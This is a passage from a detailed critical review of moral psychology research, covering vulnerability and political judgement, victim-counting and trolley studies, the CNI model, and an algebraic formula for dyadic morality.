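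A further 920 people completed the questionnaire twice, a week apart. Their ratings were highly stable, which suggests they were not inventing answers on the spot, although some may have remembered their first answers. Those who saw the environment as vulnerable also had more moral concern for plants and animals. Those who saw the powerful as vulnerable scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of deference to established authority and hostility towards people who defy it.

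The researchers expected these links, but the link with authoritarianism raises a doubt about what the questionnaire measures. If people who defer to authority rate the police as more vulnerable, their ratings may reflect respect for the police as well as a belief that officers are likely to get hurt.

### The same order with different gaps

Manne writes in a press release for the University at Buffalo that conservatives view all these groups and ideals "as equally vulnerable". Gray similarly says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What Polarization Teaches us About Harm and Human Understanding* that many conservatives see everyone as "more or less equal" in vulnerability.

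These summaries overstate the finding. Womick told Dolan that people across the political spectrum, including the extremes, tended to agree on the order of the four clusters. Both extreme liberals and extreme conservatives rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. But the extreme left saw transgender people as highly vulnerable and chief executives as almost invulnerable, while the extreme right rated the groups closer together.

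An invented example shows how this differs from rating everyone equally. Suppose a liberal rates the vulnerability of transgender people at 6.5 on a seven-point scale and that of chief executives at 1.5, while a conservative rates them at 4.5 and 3.5. Both think transgender people are more vulnerable, but the liberal's gap is five points and the conservative's is one. Now suppose a new law would protect transgender employees at some cost to companies. The liberal will have little doubt about who needs protecting. The conservative sees so small a difference in vulnerability that the cost, or a dislike of regulation, could easily decide whether they support the law.

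Womick thinks the shared ranking could help bridge political divides. The agreement is real, but it may be partly due to how the researchers chose the clusters. Anyone who accepts that one group is marginalised and another is powerful has already partly judged which is more vulnerable.

The researchers also conclude that liberals see vulnerability as a feature of groups, whereas conservatives see it as more individual. Small gaps between average ratings are weak evidence for this. The psychologist Stewart-Williams accepts the conclusion in *Who Counts as a Victim?*, a post about the paper, but one of his readers commented that conservatives may just agree less with each other about which groups are victims. If half of the conservatives in a survey rated the police 6 and immigrants 2, and the other half did the reverse, the police and immigrants would both average 4, even though every conservative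 saw a large difference between them. The researchers could check this by calculating the gap between each person's own ratings.

The same reader pointed out that many conservatives complain of reverse racism and sexism, so they might show larger gaps if researchers asked about white people and men. Liberals may also be more likely to use the ends of any rating scale. Researchers could test this by asking both sides about something without political meaning, such as how easily various objects break.

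### Predicting political views

In the first main study, 400 people judged six cases, including college students burning an American flag and the detention of illegal immigrants at the border. They rated how immoral each case was, from one to five, and how vulnerable its target was. Liberals and conservatives each condemned the cases that usually upset their own side. But participants' ratings of vulnerability predicted their moral judgements better than their politics did.

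This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers compared a specific question with a general one. Asking a neighbour what she thinks of bicycles is a better way to predict whether she will buy one than asking whether she likes the outdoors. Likewise, a question about the flag's vulnerability is likely to predict views on flag-burning better than a question about being liberal or conservative, whatever the psychology behind those views.

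The fourth study compared assumptions of vulnerability with moral foundations, the rival explanation of political disagreement. The researchers asked 484 people for their positions on eight issues, such as transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance, and measured their ideology, assumptions of vulnerability and moral foundations. The assumptions explained some differences in political views that the foundations did not, and they predicted views on the environment and marginalised groups much better than the foundations did. In the published abstract, the researchers claim only that the assumptions "usually" do better.

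The comparison has the same problem as the one with political orientation. The vulnerability questionnaire covers groups that are the subject of political disputes, while measures of moral foundations mostly cover broad concerns such as loyalty or respect for authority. A fairer comparison would also use specific questions about the foundations, such as whether a proposed law on transgender rights treats people fairly or shows disrespect for tradition. If assumptions of vulnerability still predicted people's positions better, the researchers would have much stronger evidence for their account.

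The abstract attributes moral disagreement to "different understandings of harm, not different foundations". Two earlier experiments, reported in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, suggest that both matter. The researchers varied which political group the moral foundations questions were about. In one experiment, when the questions concerned conservatives, more conservative participants showed greater concern about harm than more liberal ones did, which fits the idea that concern about harm depends on who the victim is. In the other, conservatives placed more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity even when the questions concerned political moderates. The researchers concluded that the two sides differ partly because each favours its own group and partly because they have different moral concerns.

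Favouring one's own group could also explain some of the findings about vulnerability. Conservatives may give police officers higher vulnerability ratings than liberals do because they feel closer to the police. But conservatives, like liberals, rate immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than the police, which counts against group loyalty as the only explanation. Group loyalty could still explain why the gap between these ratings differs between conservatives and liberals.

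### Quick reactions and charitable choices

People answering a questionnaire may say what they think their political side expects. To get around this, the researchers gave 278 people a reaction-time task. A word connected with one of the four clusters appeared briefly, followed by an ambiguous symbol, and participants guessed whether the symbol stood for something vulnerable. The symbol gave no useful information, so anyone who guessed "vulnerable" more often after one word than another was probably responding to the word.

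These guesses correlated highly with the same people's questionnaire ratings, and participants' politics predicted both. Dolan takes this as evidence that assumptions of vulnerability are deeply rooted in the unconscious mind. The task shows that people make the connection quickly. But participants saw the words, and some may have deliberately answered as if the question were about the words, which would also make the two measures agree. A quick association can also come from familiar phrases. Someone who has heard hundreds of speeches about vulnerable immigrants will link the two words even if she has never thought much about the claim.

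To study behaviour, the researchers then asked 186 people to choose repeatedly between two real charities, each linked to one of the clusters, and promised to donate money according to the choices. The charities included a climate action fund and one supporting police survivors. Participants were more likely to choose a charity if they had rated the group it supported as highly vulnerable.

This is better evidence than another rating scale because the choices had real consequences, but those consequences were small for the participants, since the money came from the researchers. The result also concerns helping, not condemning. Someone who likes the police may choose a police charity and describe the police as vulnerable without one causing the other.

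### The executive and the homeless person

Only an experiment that changes how vulnerable someone seems can show whether vulnerability affects moral judgement. In the published version of this experiment, 506 people read a story about a wealthy corporate executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. The researchers randomly assigned them to write about how the executive might be vulnerable to harm, to write about how the homeless person might be, or only to read the story.

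Everyone judged the same refusal, and participants who had written about the executive's vulnerability judged it less immoral. Dolan reports that writing about the homeless person made the refusal seem "significantly more wrong", but the results in the eight-study preprint do not support a claim that strong. The homeless person may already have seemed so vulnerable that writing about their vulnerability could add little.

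The clearer of these two results concerns the executive, who is the agent in the story, whereas assumptions of vulnerability are supposed to explain how people identify victims. Making him seem vulnerable reduced condemnation, as moral typecasting predicts, because people who see someone as a victim tend to see him as less of a culprit. The result therefore supports the theory's general claim about agents and patients more directly than its claim that people condemn an act because they see its target as vulnerable.

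Writing about the executive may also have changed what participants believed about the story. One might have imagined that he feared being robbed if he took out his wallet, and another that he was secretly in debt. Either would be an ordinary excuse for refusing, so participants may have judged him less harshly because of the excuse and not because he seemed vulnerable. They may also have felt sympathy for him, as people often do after thinking about someone's troubles for a few minutes. The group that only read the story did no writing, so comparing it with the others can't separate these effects. It would be better to have some participants write about a neutral subject, such as the executive's daily routine, and use them as the comparison group.

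The experiment shows that attention to vulnerability can change a verdict, but it does not show that liberals and conservatives reach different verdicts because they differ over who is vulnerable. To test that, researchers could take an act on which the two sides disagree, persuade them to agree on how vulnerable its target is, and see whether the disagreement about the act shrinks.

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, suggests in Manne's press release that messages, media coverage or education could shift people's judgements by drawing attention to how vulnerable a target is. The experiment gives this some support, but it tested only one fictional refusal. Changing a settled opinion about immigration or policing is likely to be much harder.

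### Whether these beliefs are already moral

Goya-Tocchetto says that political disagreement comes from different assumptions about vulnerability "rather than fundamentally different moral values". This contrast works only if the assumptions are factual beliefs, separate from moral judgements. The questionnaire's wording makes that doubtful, because it asks how vulnerable groups are to mistreatment. To mistreat people is to treat them worse than one should, so the question is already partly about right and wrong.

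"Victimisation" has the same difficulty, because Gray and Kubin define a victim as someone harmed "without good reason, justification, or precedent". Supporters of the death penalty may accept that an execution harms a murderer, but they do not see him as a victim, because they think the harm is justified. Gray and Kubin cite a survey in which 64 per cent of American adults supported the death penalty for murder. A supporter and an opponent could agree on everything an execution does to a prisoner and still disagree about whether the state is victimising him. Their disagreement is moral, but the questionnaire would record it as a difference in assumptions of vulnerability.

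If so, the surveys show less than they seem to. Suppose a woman says that immigrants are highly vulnerable to victimisation because she believes the authorities treat them unjustly. We would expect her to condemn detaining them at the border too. The researchers would be using one moral judgement to predict another, which could help explain why the questionnaire predicts political views so well.

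People may also differ in how broadly they use the same words. Gray and Kubin discuss concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the spread of terms such as "bullying", "abuse" and "trauma" to milder and more varied experiences. Their examples include liberals who see harm in "Merry Christmas" and conservatives who see it in American football players kneeling during the national anthem. Two people could expect the same things to happen to a group but rate it differently because one counts an insult as victimisation.

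The objection applies more strongly to some answers than to others. The questions ask how open a group is to mistreatment, not whether a particular act is wrong, so someone can think prisoners very vulnerable to mistreatment and still support long sentences. "Harm", in its everyday sense, is also less moralised than the other two words, since a forest can burn or a species die out whatever anyone thinks of the people responsible. The problem is probably greatest for the divine, because it is hard to say what mistreating God could mean apart from showing undeserved disrespect.

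The theory of dyadic morality itself predicts some overlap between the two kinds of belief. According to dyadic completion, people who think an act is wrong will tend to see its target as a victim, and over time this could make the target seem more vulnerable in general. Both the stable ratings and the quick guesses are compatible with moral views shaping assumptions of vulnerability in this way. If that happens, the assumptions are partly a result of moral disagreement, and the researchers can't treat them simply as its cause.

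Researchers could test this objection by asking about risks in words that do not imply injustice. They might ask how many police officers in every thousand are assaulted each year, or how a month in detention affects a child's sleep and health. If the answers predicted moral judgements about as well as the full questionnaire does, the objection would be much weaker. If only the questions about mistreatment and victimisation predicted them, the main finding would be that people with different ideas of injustice condemn different acts, which supporters of moral foundations theory could easily accept. A simpler first step would be to analyse the existing ratings of harm separately from those of mistreatment and victimisation.

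### Other countries and likely culprits

All of this evidence comes from the United States, and most of the participants were white. The researchers recommend testing more diverse groups, because political ideology and racial identity are closely connected among Americans. A Black conservative and a white conservative may well disagree about how vulnerable the police and the people they arrest are, and a mostly white sample provides little evidence about this. People in other countries may also see the same targets differently. Where a religious minority faces persecution, for example, its holy texts could belong with the othered as much as with the divine.

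The researchers describe the four clusters as a starting point, since people may see many other groups as vulnerable. They have also studied only the victim half of the dyadic template. Womick told Dolan that the team is now looking at which groups people expect to do harm, and this could matter as much as who they expect to suffer it. Two people might agree about how vulnerable immigrants are, but if one of them also believes that immigrants are likely to commit crimes, that person could support detention to protect other victims. A questionnaire about the vulnerability of immigrants would not reveal this reason.

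## Studies of how much the number of victims matters

If people mainly cared about how many victims an act has, it would matter much less who is vulnerable. A victim-counting model predicts moral judgement from that number alone. It implies that killing five people is worse than killing one, that any two acts that kill one person are equally bad, and that an act that hurts nobody isn't wrong. The model is too crude to be a serious theory of human judgement, but it is a useful baseline, because the dyadic template is worth its extra complexity only if it explains judgements that victim-counting predicts incorrectly.

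### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues tested whom people would save. Visitors to their website chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group contained one to five characters from a set of 20, which included babies, doctors, criminals, cats and dogs. The site ran in ten languages and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

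The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age and whether they were crossing the road legally. They calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the others. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the elderly. People who judge harm by the number of victims would prefer to spare larger groups, and this preference was also widespread. It was stronger in individualistic countries than in collectivist ones, but none of the six personal characteristics they examined, such as income and religiosity, reversed it.

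A rule that only counts victims would not account for the other two preferences. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones, and a girl on her own was 15 points more likely to survive than a single adult. The four characters visitors spared most often were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The preference for humans over pets raises a more basic problem, since anyone who counts victims must first decide which beings are moral patients, and leaving out pets is already such a decision.

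The preference for children counts against the victim-counting model but gives little support to the dyadic template. The theory of dyadic morality would predict this preference because children are vulnerable, but elderly people are often frail too, and visitors readily sacrificed them. They may have favoured children because they thought a child has more years of life to lose.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the website had produced some of these preferences by forcing people to choose. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women. The others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent did. About 80 per cent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.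 Of the eight preferences in the survey, only saving more lives was more popular than equal treatment.

Awad and his co-authors replied that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as well. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

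The reply also reported data from 585,531 visitors to the website who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Setting a slider to the midpoint expressed a preference for equality, but the midpoint was not the most common choice for species, number, age or crossing legally. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier decisions, which may have encouraged people to repeat their earlier preferences, but the pattern was similar among people who moved the slider.

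People support saving more lives whichever method researchers use, while the preference for the young depends more on how the question is asked. This is good evidence for the victim-counting model in the situation that suits it best. In the scenarios, the brakes have failed and nobody wants to hurt anyone, so participants have no culprit to judge. They also choose between outcomes instead of rating how wrong anyone's behaviour was.

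### Equal counts with unequal verdicts

Philosophers have long used cases in which the numbers of people killed and saved stay the same but the method of killing changes. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, he can push a large man off a bridge, and the man's body will stop the trolley. In the loop case, which lies between these two, the bystander diverts the trolley towards one worker, whose body stops it before it can reach the five.

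Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers to all three cases from 70,000 people for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages don't represent national opinion.

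The victim-counting model predicts equal approval in all three cases, because each sets one death against five. The researchers point to two differences that could explain the 30-point gap between switch and footbridge. In the footbridge case, the man's death is the means of saving the others and not a side effect, and the bystander has to use force on him. In the loop case, the death is also the means but no force is needed, and approval is only nine points lower than in the switch case. The larger fall comes when the bystander has to push the man. This fits the dyadic template, since someone who shoves a man to his death looks more like an attacker than someone who pulls a lever. It also fits the older idea that people follow a rule against using violence as a means to an end.

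The researchers think the shared order reflects basic mental processes. A later paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, objects that they offer no evidence for this and that people in different countries could have learned similar rules. The overall level of approval does vary between countries. It was lower where it is hard to replace old friends with new ones, perhaps because a willingness to sacrifice strangers makes a person look untrustworthy. However, *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice in at least one small community, a population of small farmers in Nicaragua.

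The high approval in the switch case might suggest that most people do count, provided that nobody has to be violent. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, tested this in a series of experiments, each with 100 Americans divided between two versions of a question. Their main results were:

| Choice | Question | Participants who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley from five people to one | Is it acceptable? | 70% |
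| Divert the trolley from five people to one | Is it required? | 36% |
| Divert the trolley from five people to an empty track | Is it required? | 92% |
| Divert the trolley from one person to another | Is it acceptable? | 28% |
| Divert the trolley from one painting to another | Is it acceptable? | 60% |

Most participants thought that saving the five was optional and that exchanging one death for another was unacceptable. Someone who only counted deaths would require the first and accept the second. Participants seem to regard killing the one person as a wrong that saving five lives can excuse. About fifty people answered each question, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

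### Separating outcomes, norms and inaction

A participant who refuses to push the man off the bridge may care a great deal about the rule against killing, care little about the five workers, or dislike intervening in anything. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that uses the CNI model to separate these explanations. The model's three parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

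Researchers who use the model write four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a hospital director can give her a drug that will stop the virus spreading but will kill her. A norm against killing forbids this. In the other two, she will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine for treatment. A norm of saving lives requires the director to let her leave, but doing so could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only severe stomach cramps in the other, so acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

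The arithmetic works as if people took up to three steps, though they need not think in this order for the model to apply. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better overall result. Otherwise, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither happens, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The last column of the table uses invented values of 0.25 for C, 0.4 for N and 0.6 for I.

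| Version | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids action, which does more good than harm | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.43 |
| Norm forbids action, which does more harm than good | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.18 |
| Norm requires action, which does more good than harm | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.73 |
| Norm requires action, which does more harm than good | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.48 |

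Researchers estimate the parameters from people's answers. In the example, improving the outcome raises the probability of acting by 0.25 whichever norm applies, so C is 0.25. Changing the norm raises it by 0.30, and dividing that by the 0.75 left after subtracting C from 1 gives an N of 0.4. The switch and footbridge cases correspond only to the first row, so researchers can't estimate all three parameters from answers to them.

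The review covers 67 studies with 16,532 participants. People with psychopathic traits are unusually willing to sacrifice one person for five. Across the studies, psychopathy had a correlation of −0.45 with N and −0.15 with C, which suggests that they care much less than others about harming the one person and, if anything, slightly less about the overall result. Counting the lives saved would therefore describe their answers to the footbridge case quite well but misrepresent their reasons.

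The model also helps explain the gap between the switch and footbridge cases. In data from 702 Polish participants, sensitivity to consequences was more closely related to answers in the switch case, and sensitivity to norms was more closely related to answers in the footbridge case. A preference for inaction made a significant difference only in the footbridge case. That preference is the least reliable of the three parameters. People's scores on it a month apart correlated at only 0.41, compared with more than 0.8 for the other two.

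Even C does not strictly measure victim-counting. In the student example, the researchers change how ill other people may become, not how many there are, and the deadly version mentions children and the elderly. A participant who let the student die to protect frail people would get a higher C score without counting anyone. N is also open to interpretation, because it measures concern about harm to the particular person the act affects first. People with more empathic concern had higher N scores, but empathic concern had no reliable link with C. Gray's group could reasonably argue that N reflects the dyadic template, though the model itself can't show this.

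### Rules, outcomes and the template

Psychologists often describe trolley cases as a contest between deontology, which judges an act by rules and duties, and utilitarianism, which judges it by its results. In *Two Minds vs Two Philosophies*, Gray and Schein argue that ordinary moral judgement doesn't divide this way, and that people who use the dyadic template pay attention to the act and its consequences together. Gray and Schein compare trolley research to studying marriage by making couples argue in a laboratory. The arguments are real, but they give a misleading picture of how most couples live.

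Liu and Ditto studied beliefs about capital punishment. They found that people who think it morally permissible also tend to believe it reduces murder, while people who think it wrong tend to believe it doesn't. Few people think an act is wrong and also leads to good results. If this is typical, trolley cases are unusual because the bad act has a good result and participants can't dispute the facts.

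Gray and Schein also ran two small experiments. In the first, participants could save five workers by flipping a switch that dropped a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, and 46 of 61 found this acceptable. Other participants read about two men on two footbridges and could choose which one to drop. Only 33 of 57 found either choice acceptable, although one man would die in both versions. In the second experiment, a switch determined which track a trolley took, but the same five people would die either way. Of 66 participants, 41 still said that picking a track was immoral.

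Gray and Schein conclude that the extra choice made participants see more agency, and so more wrongdoing. The results are further evidence that people don't judge by the number of victims alone, but both only just reach statistical significance. The second footbridge also raises a question of fairness, because the bystander has to single out one man to die while an identical man is spared. Participants may have objected to that rather than to the amount of choice.

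The larger claim, that people can't psychologically separate acts from consequences, fits poorly with the research on the CNI model. If the two were inseparable, whatever affected one should affect the other about equally. But psychopathy is linked much more strongly to N than to C, and empathic concern is reliably linked only to N. Gray and Schein can't easily dismiss these dilemmas as artificial either, because they come from real events. The story of the student is based on the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014. Some Americans thought there was a moral duty to bring him home for treatment, while others thought the risk of an outbreak made it wrong to do so.

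Gray and Schein could answer that each side in that debate probably played down the harm its own position could do. People who wanted to bring the doctor home may have thought an outbreak very unlikely, and so seen no conflict between duty and results. This is a plausible account of many public arguments, and it supports a more modest version of their thesis, that people usually care about both acts and outcomes and like to believe that the two agree. Sheskin and Baumard's results also fit the modest version, because a strict rule against killing would forbid diverting the trolley and a strict calculation of lives saved would require it. But the template gives no clear answer when people do notice a conflict, because it describes only one agent and one patient and includes no way to work out how many lives would justify pushing the man.

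### When more victims cause less concern

The victim-counting model's most basic prediction is that people care more when more people suffer, and this prediction fails if they sometimes care less. Psychologists use the term "compassion fade" for a decline in concern as the number of people in need grows. In the related identifiable-victim effect, people respond more strongly to one particular person than to anonymous or statistical victims.

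The evidence for the identifiable-victim effect is weaker than its fame suggests. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found only a small effect, and Maier and colleagues later failed to replicate the effect. Most of this research also measures willingness to help, which is different from judging an act wrong. A woman who can spare only ten pounds might give that amount whether an appeal is for one starving child or a thousand, and still believe that starving a thousand children is far worse than starving one.

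Two groups of researchers have studied how the number of victims affects people's responses to crimes and other unethical acts. Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell asked 60 people about a financial adviser who had betrayed his clients. According to the website Cognition and Culture, participants thought the crime significantly less serious when it had 30 victims than when it had three. Nordgren and McDonnell also examined 133 American court cases about negligent exposure to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould, and found that total damages fell as the number of people affected rose (Kellogg School of Management, 2010). In another experiment, people were less inclined to report wrongdoing when it had more victims.

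Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, found a similar bias. Participants were less inclined to punish someone whose unethical act had hurt several people than someone whose act had hurt one. The first experiment also found that participants awarded each victim less money when there were other victims. The difference in punishment is more important, because smaller awards to each victim can still add up to more money in total. The awards alone therefore don't show that participants cared less about the larger crime.

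Comparing judgements from different groups of people, as Konis and colleagues did, is a problem. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* explains that moral ratings are meaningful only relative to whatever a person has in mind, just as a dog can be big for a house pet and small for a mammal. Someone who reads about a fraud with 30 victims may compare it with famous frauds that ruined thousands, while someone who reads about three victims compares it with petty cheating. The larger fraud could then get the lower rating, even if both people would call it worse after seeing the two side by side.

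The court cases don't rely on rating scales, but they differ in more than the number of victims. A landlord whose lead paint poisons one child may have ignored a clear warning, while a factory that exposes hundreds of people may have given each a small dose. Juries could have had good reasons to award lower damages when there were more victims. Nordgren and McDonnell's findings suggest that concern does not always rise with numbers, but they don't prove that people regard larger crimes as less wrong.

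People respond to the amount of harm in some comparisons, as Rottman and Young found when they varied the dose. *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025) reports two experiments in which people evaluated two agents who had done similar things on different scales. The difference in scale affected praise more than blame, so counts may be better for predicting praise than for predicting blame.

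### Four cases

Four cases show how counting victims differs from judging wrongs. In the first, a man deliberately kills a child. In the second, a careful driver kills an adult in an unavoidable accident. In the third, an equally careful driver kills five adults in the same kind of accident. In the fourth, a woman shoots at a sleeping man and misses, and he never finds out. The table ranks the cases from worst (1) to least bad, once by the number of deaths and once by how wrong people would probably judge the behaviour to be.

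| Case | Deaths | Rank by count | Likely rank by wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate killing of a child | 1 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| Unavoidable accident that kills one adult | 1 | 2 (tied) | 3 (roughly tied) |
| Unavoidable accident that kills five adults | 5 | 1 | 3 (roughly tied) |
| Attempted murder that hurts nobody | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The last column combines results from several experiments, none of which produced the whole column. In Young and Saxe's stories about a food allergy, people judged failed attempts to cause harm almost as wrong as successful ones, and both far worse than accidents. The attempted murder therefore ranks just below the deliberate killing and well above either accident. The child's vulnerability should widen the gap at the top, since Restrepo Ochoa found that acts seem worse when their targets are weaker. The order of the two accidents is least certain, because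 neither study varied how many people an accident killed. Five deaths might make a driver seem slightly more careless, even to readers told that he could not have avoided them.

The ranking also depends on what people are asked to judge. If they judged punishment instead of wrongness, the attempted murder would fall further behind the killing, because Cushman found that outcomes matter much more for judgements of punishment than for judgements of wrongness. If they judged how bad the event was for the world, the accident with five deaths could well come first. An ambulance service deciding where to send its crews should care about how bad each event is for the world, and the number of victims is a sensible guide to that.

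The model does much better at judging wrongness if it counts the deaths the agent expected to cause instead of the deaths that occurred. The deliberate killing and the attempted murder then score one each, and both accidents score zero. But this version requires working out what the agent believed, so it already includes much of what the dyadic template adds. It still gives the same score to killing a child and killing an adult, and it can't explain why people approve of pulling the lever more often than pushing the man.

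No study gives a single figure for how much of human moral judgement the number of victims explains, and the answer would differ from task to task. The number predicts fairly well which of two groups people will save when the possible victims are alike, nobody is to blame and nobody has to use force. It is a poor predictor of how wrong an act seems, because an attempted murder with no victims can seem far worse than an accident with five.

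## Writing the template as equations

A victim-counting model uses only one number, so its predictions are easy to work out. The dyadic template is harder to check, because Gray's group has not given an equation for combining intention, vulnerability and damage. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) proposes one. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, wants software to compute moral judgements in two stages. A language model would read a description of an event, identify the culprit, the victim and the damage, and give each a score. A fixed formula would then turn the scores into a degree of wrongness.

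The paper contains no data. Varshney writes that he neither defends the theory against its rivals nor presents evidence that it describes people correctly, which he leaves to Gray and his colleagues. His equations are still worth checking, because a calculation can expose a gap that is easy to miss in a verbal description. If an equation fails, though, the problem may be with the equation rather than the theory.

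### From five variables to one formula

Varshney uses A for how intentional the agent seems, P for how vulnerable the patient seems, and H for how far the action seems to cause harm. S is the suffering that the observer sees, and W is how wrong the act seems. He links them with structural causal modelling, a method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which gives each variable an equation listing whatever directly influences it. In this case:

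- A, P and H each depend only on outside influences, such as the observer's culture.
- S depends on P, H and outside influences.
- W depends on A, S and outside influences.

These equations list the variables, but the paper combines them only at the end, in the formula W = k(A × P × H)^α. S no longer appears, which makes sense if suffering is simply P multiplied by H. The weight k depends on the kind of act, and is above 1 for breaking a sacred taboo and below 1 for ordinary offences. The exponent α represents a community's sensitivity. According to Varshney, a value below 1 means numbness, and a value well above 1 means even minor events cause great outrage.

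An advantage of multiplying is that the formula gives a wrongness of zero for smashing a rock, however hard the blow, because a rock's P is zero. This matches ordinary judgement, since nobody thinks it wrong to smash a rock.

The constants α and k cause more trouble. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that k is 1 and that a minor offence has a product of 0.1. Its wrongness is 0.01 if α is 2 and 0.32 if α is 0.5, so the community that is supposed to be vigilant judges the offence less harshly. Varshney's reading of α works only for products above 1, and he doesn't specify a scale. The weight k is a bigger concession. With it, two acts with the same intention, vulnerability and harm can differ in wrongness because one breaks a taboo, which is close to what Haidt's camp has long argued. Gray's group would presumably say that the taboo works by raising perceived harm, in which case its effect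 belongs in H.

Varshney also begins by claiming that everyone computes wrongness in exactly the same way and that people differ only in what they perceive. But if α varies between communities, then communities also differ in how they compute wrongness.

### The four cases

The four cases used earlier to test victim-counting can also test this formula. The scores below are invented, and k and α are both set to 1. The drivers get a small intention score because observers may suspect carelessness. The five adults share one vulnerability score because of a rule for groups discussed later.

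| Case | A | P | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child killed on purpose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| One adult killed in an unavoidable accident | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Five adults killed in an unavoidable accident | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Attempted murder that hurts nobody | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The formula ranks the killing of the child first, partly because the child is vulnerable; the deliberate killing of an adult would score only 0.54. But it ranks the attempted murder last, below unavoidable accidents, although most people would probably rank it second. Adjusting k or α can't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

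Varshney writes that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing. He describes the failed murder as having low harm rather than none, and if H is 0.1, the attempt scores 0.054, just above the accidents. That is still far too low, because in Young and Saxe's stories about a food allergy, people rated failed attempts about nine-tenths as wrong as successful ones, measured from the bottom of the scale. To match this, a shot that missed a sleeping man would need an H of about 0.9. If that harm is the death observers imagine, it depends on what the gunman intended, so his intention enters the formula twice.

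The zero also implies an older idea, that malice without a harmful result is not enough for blame. The experiments on failed attempts contradict this. Cushman describes it as the view of attribution theorists, who followed the work of Fritz Heider in the 1950s and thought that adults begin by asking who caused the harm.

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them avoids the zero. A chapter by Hommers and Anderson on how people judge wrongdoers who make amends cites several studies in which punishment followed an average of intent and damage. If people add or average, damage should make the same difference whatever the agent intended, but if they multiply, it should matter most when the intention is worst. In Young and Saxe's allergy stories, a harmful outcome raised average wrongness by 0.66 points when the character meant no harm and by 0.50 points when the character meant harm. This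 fits a sum better than a product, though ratings of deliberate harm were near the top of the seven-point scale, which may have hidden part of the increase for intended harm.

### Whose agency and whose vulnerability

Varshney writes moral typecasting, which sets agency against vulnerability, as A ∝ 1/P, so doubling one score halves the other. He describes this as a link between the agent's intentionality and the patient's vulnerability, and tells readers to apply it to A and P before calculating W.

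Taken literally, this instruction breaks the formula, because W then depends only on H. If A = 0.27/P, then A × P is always 0.27, and W becomes k(0.27 × H)^α. A murderer and a careful driver who do the same harm get the same score, whether the victim is a child or a rock.

The problem is in the labels, which need to give each being its own pair of scores. Varshney's examples each concern one being, such as a villain whom people can't pity or a victim whom they excuse. If subscript 1 marks the culprit and 2 the victim, typecasting requires A₁ × P₁ and A₂ × P₂ to be constant, while wrongness is k(A₁ × P₂ × H)^α.

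If the constant is 0.27, the chief executive who kicks a baby might have an A of 0.9 and a P of 0.3, and the baby an A of 0.3 and a P of 0.9. With H, k and α all set to 1, the kick scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the baby kicks the executive instead and does equal harm, the score is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Gray's group wanted the template to produce this contrast.

The corrected rule is still too strict. A rock has almost no vulnerability, so the rule would give it almost unlimited agency. Nor does the rule fit ordinary adults, who scored high on both capacities in the Harvard survey of minds. Varshney also proposes measuring a community's typecasting sensitivity by how fast A changes as P changes, but under his rule this rate isn't fixed for a community, because it varies with P. With the same constant, it is −3 when P is 0.3 and about −0.33 when P is 0.9. A rule under which high agency only slightly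 reduces a being's vulnerability would avoid both problems.

Varshney treats group loyalty more simply, by having observers add to the vulnerability of people in their own group and to the intentionality of outsiders. If an observer raises an adult victim's P from 0.6 to 0.8 because the victim belongs to her group, the wrongness of a deliberate killing rises from 0.54 to 0.72. This conveniently expresses the claim that political opponents share a template but see different victims. Surveys could estimate the size of the adjustment.

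### Supplying a missing victim or motive

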